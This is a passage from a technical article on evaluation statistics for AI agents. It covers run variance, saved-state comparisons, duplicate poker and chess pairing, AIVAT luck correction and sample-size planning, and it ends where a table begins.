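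*How Consistent Are LLM Agents?* (Yagubyan, 2026) used tools that always gave the same reply to the same request, so only the model and its serving could cause differences. Six models each attempted 19 office tasks ten times, for 1,140 runs. When runs differed, 60% of the first differences came in the first two steps. There were few later steps at which to differ, because the easy tasks needed only about two tool calls and the hard ones about three.

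### Different paths to the same result

Two runs can differ in almost every word and still get the same score. In Gupta and colleagues' data, only 24% of all pairs of runs gave answers that a model judge rated as different. Yagubyan found that final messages were identical less than 5% of the time, even when the agent had used the same tools in the same order.

Larger differences between paths can also be harmless. In Mehta's data, Llama took four or more distinct action sequences in ten runs on about half of the questions, yet its most common answer was right on 73% of those questions. *Explicit Trajectory Diversity for RL-Based Post-Training of LLM Agents* (2026) gives an example in which an agent had to put a spray bottle in a cabinet in a simulated household. The agent took several routes in eight runs and succeeded every time. A task that both agents always solve adds no run noise to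 the comparison, however much their paths differ.

Some differences between paths matter more than others. Yagubyan found that agents succeeded 90.2% of the time in the settings where they chose tools most consistently, and 61.2% in the rest. Variation in the details they gave those tools, such as the wording of a search, had no significant correlation with success (0.12). Those details could still matter, because the correlation's 95% interval, judging by the reported significance level, runs to about 0.34 and so includes the 0.32 found for tool choice.

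In Gonuguntla's 359 continuations by the same model, many paths changed but no result changed between success and failure. This is weak evidence that results are stable, because the models solved at most 3% of the problems in these conditions and nearly every path ended in failure. Five results, on three problems, changed after a switch of models.

The path matters most on tasks that an agent sometimes solves and sometimes fails. In *Divergent Paths*, Gill, Gogia and Guzmán (2026) selected such tasks and ran each model 50 times on each. Simple classifiers given only the actions and the environment's replies could separate successes from failures with scores of 0.77 to 0.95, where 0.5 is guesswork and 1 is perfect. These tasks produce the run noise that an evaluator wants shared draws to cancel, so it helps little that detours on easy tasks are harmless.

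### Which kinds of work vary most

Scores vary most when a task is near the limit of what the agent can do. In *Fork-and-Flush*, Cai, Ziakas and colleagues (2026) tested three sizes of Qwen model on logic puzzles with 10 to 100,000 variables. They scored each run from 0 (no better than guessing) to 1 (as good as a strong conventional solver). Scores barely differed between runs when the puzzle was trivial or hopeless, and differed most when the average score was about one half.

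Cai and colleagues read this as a sign that runs explore distinct groups of ideas, but part of the pattern is arithmetic. A score between 0 and 1 has little room to vary when its average is close to either end, and the variance of a pass-or-fail score, p(1 − p), is highest when the pass rate p is one half. Either way, most run noise comes from tasks of middling difficulty. If A is much stronger than B, those are different tasks for each agent, so little of the noise cancels when one agent's score is subtracted from the other's.

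Results of open-ended research can vary a great deal between runs. In one of Cai and colleagues' optimisation tasks, eight runs of the same agent from the same start finished with best scores between 68.3 and 100.0, and the gaps persisted after much more computing. In *Automating ML for Science*, Zhong, Li and colleagues (2026) gave Claude Opus 4.6 twelve hours to improve published scientific models and repeated six of the benchmarks. The table shows the improvement in each of four runs.

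| Benchmark | Four runs | Main source of the gain |
|---|---|---|
| DART-Eval (genomics) | 6.1%, 5.8%, 6.4%, 6.2% | Routine engineering |
| Mars-Bench (images of Mars) | 46.4%, 45.1%, 47.6%, 44.3% | A stronger standard component |
| PFDelta (electricity networks) | 64.4%, 65.3%, 32.5%, 29.4% | A new training objective |

In PFDelta, the agent found the key idea in two of four runs. If its true chance of finding the idea is one half, half of all single-run comparisons between this agent and an identical copy would show a gap of more than 30 points. Sharing random draws is unlikely to make two different agents have the same idea. Zhong and colleagues conclude that gains from insight vary more than gains from engineering. This is plausible, but PFDelta is their only clear example of an insight.

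Ambiguous instructions and complicated tasks also increase variation. On a scale from 0 to 1, Yagubyan's agents scored 0.52 for agreement on the details of tool calls when requests were ambiguous and 0.72 when they were clear. *SaaS-Bench* (2026), a test of office work in commercial web software, reports the most variable scores on tasks that span several applications, where an agent has more decisions to make. *Selective Rollout* (2026) found that early disagreement between runs can predict variable final rewards. It predicted them best after 10 to 15 steps of simulated household tasks, but no better than chance for one type of task.

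### Starting both agents from the same saved state

One remedy is to run a task partway, save the full state, and have both agents continue from identical copies. This removes differences in luck before the save. But the test now measures which agent is better at finishing from that state, not which is better at the whole task.

*Reach or Solve?* (Liu and Qian, 2026) separates an agent's ability to reach a workable state from its ability to finish the task from there. An agent's success rate is the share of attempts in which it reaches a workable state, multiplied by the share of those that it finishes. Suppose agent A reaches a workable state in 60% of attempts and finishes 80% of those, for a success rate of 48%. Agent B reaches a workable state in 40% of attempts and finishes 90% of those, for a success rate of 36%. If both agents were tested from identical saved states, B could look better,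 although A solves more tasks from the start.

Two agents can differ greatly in how often they reach a state close to success. Liu and Qian compared two versions of a model in simulated household tasks, one trained on demonstrations and the other trained further by trial and error. The second version reached a state exactly two actions from success about six times as often. To test how well each version finished from such states, Liu and Qian had both continue from the same ones, with the same history, remaining budget and seeds. Scoring each version only on the states it reached itself would not have been fair, because a weak agent may get that far only on easy tasks. For the overall success rate, they counted every attempt that never reached a workable state as a failure.

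Saved states replace tasks in the variance formula from earlier. Running hundreds of continuations from one state gives a precise estimate for that state but little information about others, so an evaluator needs many states, preferably from both agents' runs. The choice of states also affects what the comparison measures. *AgentRewind* (2026) starts both sides of its comparison from copies of a run that has already failed repeatedly. This shows whether going back to an earlier point helps a stuck agent, but not how much it helps on ordinary tasks.

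A complete save has several parts. *Attributing Agent Failures to Their History Needs an Executed Counterfactual* (2026) lists the environment, the running processes with their random streams, and the history the agent can see. Leaving something out can ruin the comparison:

- In *Returning to Development States* (2026), a coding agent whose progress was in a database solved four of five attempts from full snapshots and none of five when only the source code came back.
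- The conversation matters as well as the files. Cai and colleagues had agents branch from a saved workspace and kept the best branch. Across 11 tasks the average score was 0.57 when the branches inherited the conversation and 0.71 when they started a fresh one.

Gonuguntla rebuilt each state by rerunning the recorded commands instead of saving a copy. Of 11,702 repeated commands, 99.99% returned the same status code as before, which is good evidence that this method works for sealed coding tasks. It would be riskier with live services.

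Even a perfect copy of the environment only ensures that two runs start from the same state. *Where to Learn and How Far to Roll Out* (2026) warns that copies of a running container can still behave differently when they depend on outside services or background events. The models' sampling also differs between runs. *RippleCP* (2026) compares pairs of continuations without a controllable sampling seed and finds that the difference within a single pair can change sign when the comparison is repeated, so it repeats the unstable cases.

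Reading B's continuation from an old recording of B on the same problem, instead of doing a new run, can give the wrong outcome. Gonuguntla tested this for switches between models. The recordings matched the real outcomes at least 96% of the time, but only because almost every run failed. They were wrong for all three runs that succeeded, and they also showed two successes that did not happen.

### Scoring shorter segments

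An evaluator can also score the agents before their paths separate much. In the simple model with q = 0.9, the correlation between the two agents' scores is 0.59 after 10 steps and 0.09 after 100. The test then measures which agent has made more progress by the point of scoring.

That answer is useful only if early progress predicts final success, and it may not. A careful agent might spend ten steps reading while a hasty one edits the wrong file. In one of Gonuguntla's tests, the larger model used up its 50 steps without submitting an answer in 24 of 30 runs, against 17 of 30 for the smaller one. The larger model may have checked its work more thoroughly, or the context or step limit may have suited it less well. A score for speed would penalise thoroughness even on tasks where it improves the final result.

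Milestones are safer than step counts. If one agent books the flight first and the other books the hotel first, "either booking is complete" is a better milestone than "the hotel is booked" because it treats both orders alike. Liu and Qian's measure, the number of valid actions still needed for success, is even better, but it requires an environment in which software can try every possible continuation. That is feasible in a small simulated house but not for most real work.

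Adding up the segment results doesn't solve the problem either. If both agents start every segment from the same saved states, the total leaves out how well each agent sets up its own next segment. In all of Liu and Qian's comparisons, using the better-trained version for the final part of a task helped more when that version had also done the earlier part.

### Averaging repeats

Running both agents several times on every task and averaging the scores still measures which agent does better, from start to finish, on tasks like these. This works no matter how early the runs split, but it reduces only the run term of the variance.

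For long runs, a few extra repeats can also replace shared draws. When ρ within a task is 0.09, ten pairs of runs with shared draws are about as precise as eleven pairs without them. An evaluator may reasonably prefer to run the eleventh pair than to set up shared draws.

One run per question is too few to rank models reliably. When Mehta repeatedly drew a single run per question for each of four models, the models ranked differently in 29.3% of the draws than in the full set of ten runs. Their accuracies ranged from 72.2% to 81.5%, with less than two points between the top two and between the bottom two.

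The evaluator has to average the scores, not combine the answers. Taking the majority answer from ten runs raised Llama's accuracy from 73.6% to 78.0% and lowered Gemini 3 Pro's from 72.2% to 71.7%, so Llama's lead grew from 1.4 points to 6.3. That is the right comparison for someone who plans to run the agent ten times and take a vote. Keeping the best of several runs also measures something different from the average. Claude's best result on PFDelta was a 65.3% improvement and its average was 47.9%, and someone who will run the agent only once should expect the average.

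## Games between agents: the same deal or opening with sides swapped

When two agents play poker against each other, one wins what the other loses. A strong hand for agent A is therefore bad luck for agent B, and sharing random draws within a single game does not cancel that luck. To correct for this, the organiser of a duplicate match deals the same cards again with the players' seats reversed and combines the two results. Similarly, two chess programs play the same opening twice, swapping colours for the second game.

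A holds the better cards in only one of the two games, so A's good luck in one tends to go with bad luck in the other, as with antithetic runs. The saving factor is still 1/(1 − ρ), where ρ is now the correlation between A's result and B's result when each holds the same cards.

### Two deals, each played twice

In Texas hold'em, each player gets two private cards. Up to five shared cards then appear in stages, with a round of betting at each stage. A player who won't match a bet folds and loses the chips already staked. The table shows how many chips player A wins or loses when two players replay a deal.

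| Deal | A has the first hand | A has the second hand | A's total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Aces against kings, both agents bet alike | +20 | −20 | 0 |
| Aces against kings, A loses less with the kings | +20 | −14 | +6 |
| Queens against 7-6, two more sevens appear | +2 | +40 | +42 |
| Queens against 7-6, the shared cards don't help the 7-6 | +2 | −6 | −4 |

In the first row, playing the deal only once would make A look 20 chips better than B, but replaying it with sides swapped removes the whole lead. In the second row, A comes out ahead because it lost less with the kings than B did.

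The last two rows show how luck can still affect the result when the agents bet differently. When A holds the queens, it raises heavily at once and B folds, so the shared cards never appear. When B holds the queens, it raises only a little, and A stays in with the 7-6. The shared cards then determine whether A wins 40 chips or loses 6. Because they affect only one of the two playings, their effect doesn't cancel out, and A's total swings by 46 chips although neither agent chose differently before those cards appeared. The same problem arises when two runs diverge and a random event occurs in only one of them.

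### How much duplicate matches save

Organisers of computer poker competitions adopted the method early. Littman and Zinkevich (2006), in *The 2006 AAAI Computer Poker Competition*, describe matches of 1,000 hands, each replayed with the seats reversed. In one of the two tournaments, every pair of programs played 20 such double matches, or 40,000 hands. The winner, Hyperborean, beat the runner-up by 0.051 small bets a hand, with a standard error of 0.017. The organisers calculated that error from the 20 double matches rather than from single hands, so links between hands in the same match could not distort it. The other tournament had only six double matches for each pair of programs, and the organisers trusted its error estimates less.

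They did not measure how much the replays helped. Davidson (2014), in *The Baseline Approach to Agent Evaluation*, measured this for the 2013 competition by analysing the same hands twice, once as independent results and once as duplicate pairs. The table covers matches between the strongest entrants, with averages and saving factors calculated from Davidson's match-by-match results.

| Game | Average cut in standard error | Range | Saving factor |
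|---|---|---|---|
| Two players, fixed bet sizes | 63% | 57% to 67% | 7.3 |
| Three players, fixed bet sizes | 29% | 17% to 45% | 2.0 |
| Two players, no limit on bets | 20% | 15% to 23% | 1.6 |

The saving is much smaller in no-limit poker, probably because a few very large pots produce most of the variance and the pot often grows large in only one of the two plays of a deal. Davidson had already removed some of the luck from the no-limit results. When a player had bet everything before all the shared cards appeared, he replaced the actual result with its average over the cards still to come. The factor of 1.6 is the additional saving from the replay. Across all the no-limit entrants, including weak ones, the replay reduced the standard error by only about 15%, a saving factor of 1.4.

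Language models mostly play the no-limit game. *Game Arena* (2026) shuffles decks for 100 hands in advance and has two models play each sequence twice, swapping seats and cards the second time. Its developers knew of no earlier poker benchmark for language models that did this. They note that the models soon face different situations because they bet differently and form different impressions of their opponents. Davidson's 1.6 is therefore a more sensible expectation than 7.3, though the 2013 programs played quite differently from language models.

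Poker arenas for AI models need the precision gained by replaying each deal with sides swapped. *Schedule, Rank, Profile* (2026) rates 28 models at two-player no-limit hold'em, and the 95% intervals of many models ranked next to each other overlap.

### Forgetting the first playing

A duplicate match works only if the players forget the first playing, which Davidson considers practically impossible for people. Organisers of matches between people and programs have therefore used teams of two people, who play the same program with the cards swapped between them. The result measures the team rather than each player. In one 1,000-hand match that Davidson analysed, the team lost by 0.78 big blinds a hand (the big blind is the larger of two forced bets), or about 2.5 standard errors. One player roughly broke even, while the other lost 1.6 big blinds a hand.

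A language model retains nothing between conversations unless the software around it keeps a record. An agent with a notes file or saved transcript could use it to identify a repeated deal and its opponent's cards. If only one agent has such a record, it gains an unfair advantage that playing more hands will not remove. The evaluator should restore both agents' memories to the same saved copy before the second playing, as the 2006 organisers did when they reset the programs after every match.

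If learning about the opponent is part of the skill under test, the evaluator can let the agents keep their memory for a whole match and reset it before the replay, instead of resetting it after every hand. The evaluator could also swap the suits in the replay, turning every heart into a spade and so on. This doesn't change the value of any hand in hold'em, but it makes the deal harder to recognise.

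OS Poker, an online contest run by Softmax, replays each deal in the next hand. At each decision, the server sends the model only its instructions, its own cards and the public state of the table, which reduces the risk that an agent will use what it remembers from the first hand.

### Games with more than two seats

With more than two players, one replay no longer balances the luck. In OS Poker's six-player game, everyone moves three seats round the table for the second playing. Players who sit opposite each other therefore swap hands, so the deal affects both alike. They never hold the other four hands, so card luck still affects their scores against the rest of the table. Playing the deal six times, once for each rotation, would give every player every hand.

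Even that leaves the order of the opponents unchanged. The 2013 three-player competition used all six possible seatings; with four players, there are 24. *Adapting Rules of Official International Mahjong for Online Players* (2026) compares a four-player test in fixed seats with one that switches seats on the same deals. The programs ranked differently in the two tests because going first is an advantage. Correcting the fixed-seat scores for that advantage restored the right order. In repeats with four of the 24 seatings, the corrected rankings agreed in all but one case, where two programs had very close scores.

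### Chess openings and the five pair scores

In chess, the opening can favour one side. The developers of Stockfish, an open-source chess program, test proposed changes on Fishtest, which runs games on many contributors' computers. Two versions of the program play a pair of games from each opening, swapping colours for the second game. A win scores 1 and a draw ½, so a pair can score 0, ½, 1, 1½ or 2. Stockfish's *Statistical Methods and Algorithms in Fishtest* calls the model based on these five pair scores pentanomial, in contrast to the trinomial model, which counts single wins, draws and losses.

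Suppose version A plays 100 pairs against version B, with these results:

| A's score in the pair | Results | Number of pairs |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | Two losses | 4 |
| ½ | A loss and a draw | 16 |
| 1 | A win and a loss, or two draws | 54 |
| 1½ | A win and a draw | 20 |
| 2 | Two wins | 6 |

A scores 104 points from 200 games, or 52%. The pair scores have a variance of 0.188, which gives the 52% a standard error of 2.2 percentage points. An analyst who treats the 200 games as independent gets a different answer, and that answer depends on how the 54 middle pairs came about:

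| The 54 pairs that scored 1 | Wins, draws and losses | Standard error from single games | Standard error from pairs |
|---|---|---|---|
| 24 with a win and a loss, 30 with two draws | 56, 96, 48 | 2.5 points | 2.2 points |
| All with two draws | 32, 144, 24 | 1.9 points | 2.2 points |

In the first row, many openings favour one colour strongly enough to decide both games. Each of those pairs is exactly even, but counting its win and loss as separate games inflates the variance estimate. A test based on that estimate would need about 38% more games than necessary.

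In the second row, A tends to get the same result in both games of a pair, perhaps because some openings suit A's style with either colour. A standard error calculated from single games is then too small, which makes A's lead look more certain than it is. Pair scores give the right standard error in both cases, provided the pairs are independent.

In 2019, contributors to TalkChess, a forum for chess programmers, measured how much variance falls when each opening is played twice with sides swapped. They used a set of openings called the 2moves book. Michel (2019), in *Fixed nodes games and the pentanomial model*, found about 15% less variance from pairs than from single games. In the same discussion, Kai Laskos found reductions of 12% in one test, 9% with only the book's most balanced openings, and 17% in a 400-game test with longer thinking time. These reductions give saving factors of only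 1.1 to 1.2.

The contributors also debated whether the cause was that the openings favoured one colour by varying amounts or that closely related versions tended to play similar games. If similarity were the cause, closely related versions should gain more than distant ones. Laskos found the same 12% for two successive versions as for two versions further apart, which suggests that the openings were the cause. Two identical copies that searched a fixed number of positions were an exception. They played the same game twice, so every pair scored exactly 1.

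The size of the openings' bias roughly supports the same explanation. Chess players measure strength in Elo points, and a 100-point lead means an expected score of 64%. Laskos estimated that the bias had a standard deviation of 53 points by one method and about 70 by another. By Michel's approximate formula, biases of these sizes would cut the variance by 6% and 11%, so the openings can account for much, and possibly nearly all, of the measured reduction.

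The 2019 percentages apply to that book, not to openings in general. Suppose two equal programs play openings so good for White that White wins half the games and draws the rest. The variance of the pair scores is then half what one would calculate from single games, a saving factor of 2. But if White always won, each program would score 1 in every pair, even if one was better.

A smaller variance alone therefore doesn't make one book better than another. Fishtest sets its targets in normalised Elo, which is scaled so that the expected length of a test doesn't depend on the book or the share of draws. Fishtest also estimates how biased a book is from the gap between the pair and single-game calculations.

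### Subtracting luck instead of replaying it

An evaluator can also have the agents play each deal once and estimate afterwards how lucky each one was. Davidson proposed having a third program play against itself with the same cards. If the program wins 15 chips from the first seat, that seat probably had the better cards, so the evaluator subtracts some multiple of those 15 chips from the score of the agent that sat there. The correction averages zero as long as each agent sits in each seat equally often. In two-player poker with fixed bets, it cut the standard error for the top entrants by 64.5% on average, about as much as a duplicate match did. The agents don't have to forget anything, and people can receive individual scores.

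AIVAT, a more powerful method from Burch, Schmid and colleagues (2017), in *AIVAT*, goes through a hand one event at a time. It needs a value function, which is a formula or program that estimates how much a player can expect to win from any position. For each chance event, it adds a correction to the player's result:

**correction = average estimated value before the event − estimated value after what actually happened.**

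Suppose one of three equally likely cards is about to appear. The value function rates A's position as +6, 0 or −3, depending on the card, for an average of +1.

| Card | Estimated value for A | Correction | A's result | Corrected result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Good | +6 | −5 | +8 | +3 |
| Neutral | 0 | +1 | −1 | 0 |
| Bad | −3 | +4 | −4 | 0 |
| Average | +1 | 0 | +1 | +1 |

The estimates in the second column are wrong for every card, but A's average result is still +1 after the correction. The corrections always average zero because the method subtracts each estimate from the average estimate. AIVAT is therefore unbiased with any value function, and better estimates only make it more precise. In this example, the correction reduces the variance from 26 to 2.

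AIVAT applies the same correction to a player's own choices if the evaluator knows the probability of each choice. Good poker players bluff at random, so an opponent can be lucky or unlucky in when the bluffs come. AIVAT treats each bluff as another random draw. It also averages over all the private cards the player could have held, weighted by how likely the player was to act the same way with them. This works because the opponent could not see those cards and would have acted the same way whichever ones the player held.

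Burch and colleagues tested each part of the method on a million hands of no-limit hold'em between two copies of a program:

| Method | Standard deviation per hand | Saving factor |
|---|---|---|
| Counting chips | 26.0 chips | 1 |
| Correcting for the cards (an older method, MIVAT) | 21.3 chips | 1.5 |
| Also averaging over one player's possible cards | 16.1 chips | 2.6 |
| AIVAT, with one player's strategy known | 8.1 chips | 10.3 |

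The factor was still 10.0 when one copy played a much stronger program. However, the results depend on how well the value function fits. In Leduc hold'em, a tiny version of poker, AIVAT removed 99.8% of the standard deviation when both players used the strategy from which the estimates were computed. Against an opponent that called or raised at random, it removed between 48% and 75%, depending on whose strategies the evaluator knew.

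The tenfold saving requires one player's exact action probabilities for every hand it might hold. A poker program can supply these, but a language model can't easily do so because it chooses an action after long sampled reasoning. When two language models play each other, the evaluator may be able to correct only for the cards, which gives a saving of about 1.5 times, close to what Davidson measured for no-limit duplicate matches. AIVAT suits a contest between a language model and a conventional program, since the program can supply its probabilities.

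Kim and Sandholm (2026), in *Heuristic Pathologies and Further Variance Reduction via Uncertainty Propagation*, add that the evaluator must choose the value function before seeing the results. They evaluated 10,000 hands that the poker program Pluribus had played against professionals, using value functions tuned to those same hands. With one tuning, all 14 players appeared to win more than two big blinds a hand, which is impossible because their winnings must sum to zero. With other tunings, they could "prove" that any given player was winning and also that the same player was losing.

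Knowing a player's strategy also greatly reduced the error on the same hands. Pluribus's developers, who had its probabilities, used AIVAT to cut the standard error from 88 to 25 thousandths of a big blind per hand, which reduces the number of hands needed by a factor of about 12. Without those probabilities, an earlier form of MIVAT only reached 85. Kim and Sandholm reached 75 by giving less weight to hands whose estimates were uncertain, at the risk of some bias. They report needing 43% fewer hands, but relative to their own unweighted estimate, whose error of 99 was worse than with no correction. Compared with counting chips, the reduction is 27%.

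### Language models against a poker program

*GTO Wizard Benchmark* (Provost, Ilenic and colleagues, 2026) uses AIVAT to score language models against GTO Wizard AI, a superhuman poker program. Each model plays 5,000 hands of two-player no-limit hold'em against the program. AIVAT can use the program's known strategy, so it doesn't require the models' strategies.

The correction can reverse a result. GPT-5.4, at its highest reasoning setting, won chips from the program but scored as a clear loser:

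| Step | Big blinds per 100 hands |
|---|---|
| Chips actually won | +29.1 |
| Averaged over all the hands GTO Wizard AI could have held | +5.5 |
| Minus luck in the cards | −9.6 |
| Minus luck in GTO Wizard AI's random choices | −13.8 |
| Corrected score | −17.8 |

The corrected score has a standard error of 3.7, so the 95% interval runs from about −25 to −11. Claude Opus 4.6 also finished ahead in chips, by 20.9, but its corrected score was −20.4. An evaluator who counted only chips would have reported that two language models had beaten a superhuman program.

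Even with AIVAT, the benchmark could not reliably rank the best models. GPT-5.3 lost 16.0 at its highest setting, 1.8 less than GPT-5.4, but the standard error of that difference is 4.8. Each model receives its own deals, so the comparison between models is unpaired. Giving every model the same deals would reduce only the effect of luck that AIVAT does not already remove, which may be small.

The same benchmark can detect larger differences. *PokerSkill* (Li, Wang and Huang, 2026) used it to test models given a library of rules written by expert players. GPT-5.5 lost 5.7 big blinds per 100 hands with the rules and 13.2 without them. The paper describes its margins of error as one standard error in one place and as 95% intervals in another, but the improvement exceeds two standard errors under either definition.

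### Ten times or thirty times

The two 2026 papers disagree about how much AIVAT reduces the number of hands needed. Provost and colleagues give a factor of ten, while Li and colleagues give a factor of about 30 for the same benchmark. The factor of ten follows from Burch and colleagues' experiments, in which the standard deviation fell to slightly less than a third. Li and colleagues give no data or reference for their figure.

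Their figure may come from comparing two matches. GTO Wizard AI beat an older program, Slumbot, over 150,000 hands with a margin of error of 4.1 big blinds per 100 hands. GPT-5.4's match had a similar margin of error with 5,000 corrected hands, so the Slumbot match used 30 times as many. But the two matches had different players, and some players produce more variance than others, so that ratio doesn't isolate the effect of AIVAT.

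Provost and colleagues' results allow a better check, which they did not make. The gap between a model's raw chip result and its corrected score estimates the luck that AIVAT removed. If that luck is unrelated to the error that remains, the variance of the raw result is the squared gap plus the squared standard error of the corrected score. Across the 15 language-model settings they tested, the raw variance is about 12 times the corrected variance, with a 95% interval of roughly 7 to 28. The ratio is about 29 for the nine settings that lost fewer than 50 big blinds per 100 hands and about 8 for the six weaker ones.

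So both figures may be right, but for different players. The value estimates probably fit strong play better than weak play, as in the Leduc tests. The interval for the nine stronger settings is wide, about 14 to 94, so ten is the safer figure for planning a test.

Li and colleagues paid about $0.30 a hand for GPT-5.5, or $1,500 for 5,000 hands. Matching AIVAT's precision on those hands with raw chip counts would cost $15,000 if AIVAT cuts the number of hands needed by a factor of ten, and $45,000 if the factor is 30. *AV-AIVAT* (2026) claims in its title to make evaluation 74 times cheaper, but that figure includes the saving from stopping a test early once the result is clear.

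## Planning and analysing a paired test

An evaluator can rarely predict how strongly two agents' scores will be correlated, so it makes sense to measure the correlation in a small pilot before paying for the full test. The whole procedure has six steps:

1. Decide which tasks the result should apply to, and the smallest lead that would matter.
2. Run a pilot in which both agents attempt the same tasks, with at least two shared seeds per task.
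3. Estimate how much the paired differences vary between tasks and between runs.
4. Choose the number of tasks and runs, and write down the analysis in advance.
5. Freeze both agents, draw new seeds and run the test.
6. Subtract within pairs, average the differences by task, and calculate an interval from the task averages.

### A fixed list of tasks or a wider population

NIST, the US standards institute, distinguishes two kinds of accuracy in *Expanding the AI Evaluation Toolbox with Statistical Models* (2026). Benchmark accuracy is performance on a benchmark's own questions, and generalized accuracy is performance on the wider set of similar questions. In NIST's data, some pairs of models differed significantly in benchmark accuracy but not in generalized accuracy.

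Power calculations for agents often cover only the fixed list of tasks. *Identical Runs, Different Results* (2026), a study of coding agents, approximates the number of runs each agent needs as 16 × sd²/gap², where sd is the standard deviation between repeated runs and gap is the difference between the agents' scores. With a standard deviation of 1.5 points and a gap of 2 points, the formula gives nine runs, which is the number of passes through SWE-Bench-Verified that Bjarnason and colleagues recommend.

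A claim that extends beyond the tested tasks to similar problems needs more tasks. If the agents' true difference has a variance of 0.04 across tasks, as in the earlier worked example, detecting a two-point lead with 80% power takes at least 785 tasks, no matter how many passes each agent makes.

### What to estimate from the pilot

Suppose the pilot has 40 tasks and three shared seeds per task, or 240 runs. For each task, the evaluator computes the three differences between A's and B's scores, their average and their variance. Two numbers summarise the results:

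- W is the within-task variance of the differences, averaged over the tasks.
- S² is the variance of the 40 task averages.

S² includes a third of the run noise W, so the task variance is S² − W/3. If W is 0.309 and S² is 0.143, the task variance is 0.040. A single pair on a new task then has a variance of 0.040 + 0.309 = 0.349. If the two agents' own variances add up to 0.499, the paired correlation is 1 − 0.349/0.499, or 0.3.

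A small pilot gives only a rough value of ρ. These are approximate 95% intervals from 20 pairs on 20 different tasks, assuming roughly normal scores with equal variances:

| Estimated ρ | 95% interval | Saving factor |
|---|---|---|
| 0.3 | −0.16 to 0.66 | 0.9 to 2.9 |
| 0.5 | 0.07 to 0.77 | 1.1 to 4.4 |
| 0.7 | 0.37 to 0.87 | 1.6 to 7.8 |

It is safer to plan from the variance of the differences, because that variance determines the number of tasks needed. Its estimate is also uncertain. After 20 pairs, the true variance could be anywhere from 0.6 to 2.1 times the estimate, and after 100 pairs, from 0.8 to 1.35 times. A cautious evaluator with 20 pairs could multiply the estimate by 1.4, which would be high enough about 80% of the time.

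Earlier results can supplement the pilot. Miller suggests estimating the variances from old data with many answers per question. *Few Trials, Many Metrics* (2026) fits a statistical model to all of a system's tasks together, and its estimates from five trials per task stayed close to those from 80. However, it models one system at a time, so it cannot estimate the covariance between two agents.

### Checking whether shared seeds help

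The pilot's ρ combines the effect of shared tasks with the effect of shared seeds. To separate them, the evaluator can compare matched runs with reshuffled ones on the same task. Here are two agents' results on one task with four shared seeds:

| Seed | Agent A | Agent B |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Pass | Pass |
| 2 | Pass | Fail |
| 3 | Fail | Fail |
| 4 | Fail | Fail |

With matched seeds, the agents disagree in one of four pairs, or 25%. Pairing each of A's runs with B's runs on the other three seeds gives 12 mismatched pairs, and the agents disagree in seven of them, or 58%. Half the gap between those rates, 0.17, estimates the covariance from sharing seeds. For scores other than pass or fail, the mean squared difference replaces the disagreement rate.

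One task is too little evidence that sharing seeds helped, because B's only success would fall on one of A's two successful seeds half the time by chance. The evaluator therefore averages the covariance over all tasks, then shuffles B's seed labels within each task a few thousand times, recalculating the average each time. If the real matching gives a higher average covariance than 95% of the shuffles, sharing seeds probably helped. The shuffling must stay within tasks, since moving results between tasks would also remove the benefit of sharing tasks. If matched runs also took place at the same time, the check measures the combined effect of seed and timing.

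With two seeds per task, it takes roughly 85 tasks to detect a within-task correlation of 0.3 with 80% power, and nearly 800 to detect 0.1. Tasks that either agent always passes or always fails give no information about the correlation, so a real test needs more tasks than this. The check is therefore most useful for deciding whether elaborate seed matching is worth the effort. If sharing seeds takes no extra work, a pilot that found no clear benefit is little reason to stop.

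Reshuffling the pairs never changes A's average lead, only the estimate of its precision. When the runs use separate seeds, any run of A can be paired with any run of B on the same task, and Wang uses all such pairs to estimate the variance more accurately. With shared seeds, that method would miss the covariance between runs that have the same seed.

### How many tasks, and at what cost

With n tasks and k pairs of runs on each, the number of tasks needed for 80% power at the usual 5% significance level is

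**n = 7.85 × (task variance + W/k) / (smallest lead that matters)².**

This is Miller's sample-size formula with W in place of the two agents' separate run variances. The 7.85 is (1.96 + 0.84)², from the normal distribution.

Suppose an evaluator wants to detect a five-point lead between two agents that do long, expensive tasks. The budget below rests on these assumptions:

- The true success rates are 52.5% and 47.5%, and each run either passes or fails.
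- Each agent attempts each task once, and every run produces a valid score.
- The tasks are an independent random sample from a large pool, and the result should apply to the whole pool.
- Tasks are free, and the cost of the pilot is separate.
- A run costs $20. That is about right for ten times the average of 426,000 tokens in Bjarnason and colleagues' study, at an assumed $5 per million tokens.

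| Paired correlation ρ | Tasks | Runs | Cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1,566 | 3,132 | $62,640 |
| 0.3 | 1,097 | 2,194 | $43,880 |
| 0.7 | 470 | 940 | $18,800 |

An evaluator who relies on a pilot of 20 pairs could easily choose the wrong row. If the pilot gave a correlation of 0.7 but the true value was 0.37, a test with 470 tasks would have only a 49% chance of detecting the lead.

Few agent benchmarks have 1,097 tasks. With the pilot's figures above, running three pairs per task would reduce the number of tasks needed to 450, but the test would take 2,700 runs and cost $54,000. Even with unlimited runs per task, the test would need at least 126 tasks.

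One run per agent per task is cheapest when tasks are free and plentiful. If preparing each task costs money, the cheapest number of pairs is

k = √[(W / task variance) × (cost of a task / cost of a pair of runs)].

If preparing a task costs as much as running one pair, the pilot's variances give k = 2.8, so the evaluator should run three pairs per task.

Miller suggests at least 1,000 questions for a new benchmark, based on an example of detecting a three-point lead when answers contain no run noise. Correcting the arithmetic error mentioned earlier reduces the number of questions needed in that example to 727. But with one noisy answer per question and the run variance Miller assumes elsewhere, the number rises to about 3,600. The larger figure is more relevant to agents because an evaluator cannot remove their run noise by reading the probability of a single token.

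### Analysing the results

After the runs, the evaluator subtracts B's score from A's within each pair and averages the differences for each task. The n task averages are the observations. Their mean is the estimated lead, and its standard error is their standard deviation divided by √n. The paired t interval is the mean plus or minus t standard errors, where t is about 1.97 for 200 tasks and 2.09 for 20.

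Treating every pair of runs as a separate observation can make a result look far more certain than it is. Suppose two agents attempt 60 tasks with three seeds each. A alone solves 12 tasks, B alone solves five, and the results are the same with every seed. A 12 to 5 split between tasks could easily be luck (p = 0.14). Counting every pair of runs changes the split to 36 to 15 and lowers the p-value to about 0.005, although the extra seeds added no information about other tasks. *DreamBench-SWE* (2026), a test of coding agents' memory with 60 tasks and up to three seeds, therefore uses the task as its unit.

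The unit should sometimes be larger still, such as when several tasks come from the same software project or when one seed controls a whole simulated world in which an agent does many jobs. Miller found that allowing for related questions tripled the standard error on one reading test. In *OpenGameEval* (2026), where agents program computer games, grouping tasks by game world raised standard errors by only 6%. An evaluator can calculate the standard error with and without the larger grouping, and use the larger grouping if the difference is material.

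#### Single pass-or-fail runs

If each agent attempts each task once, the evidence about which agent is better comes from the tasks that only one of them solved. Here is an example with 200 tasks:

| | B solves it | B fails | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
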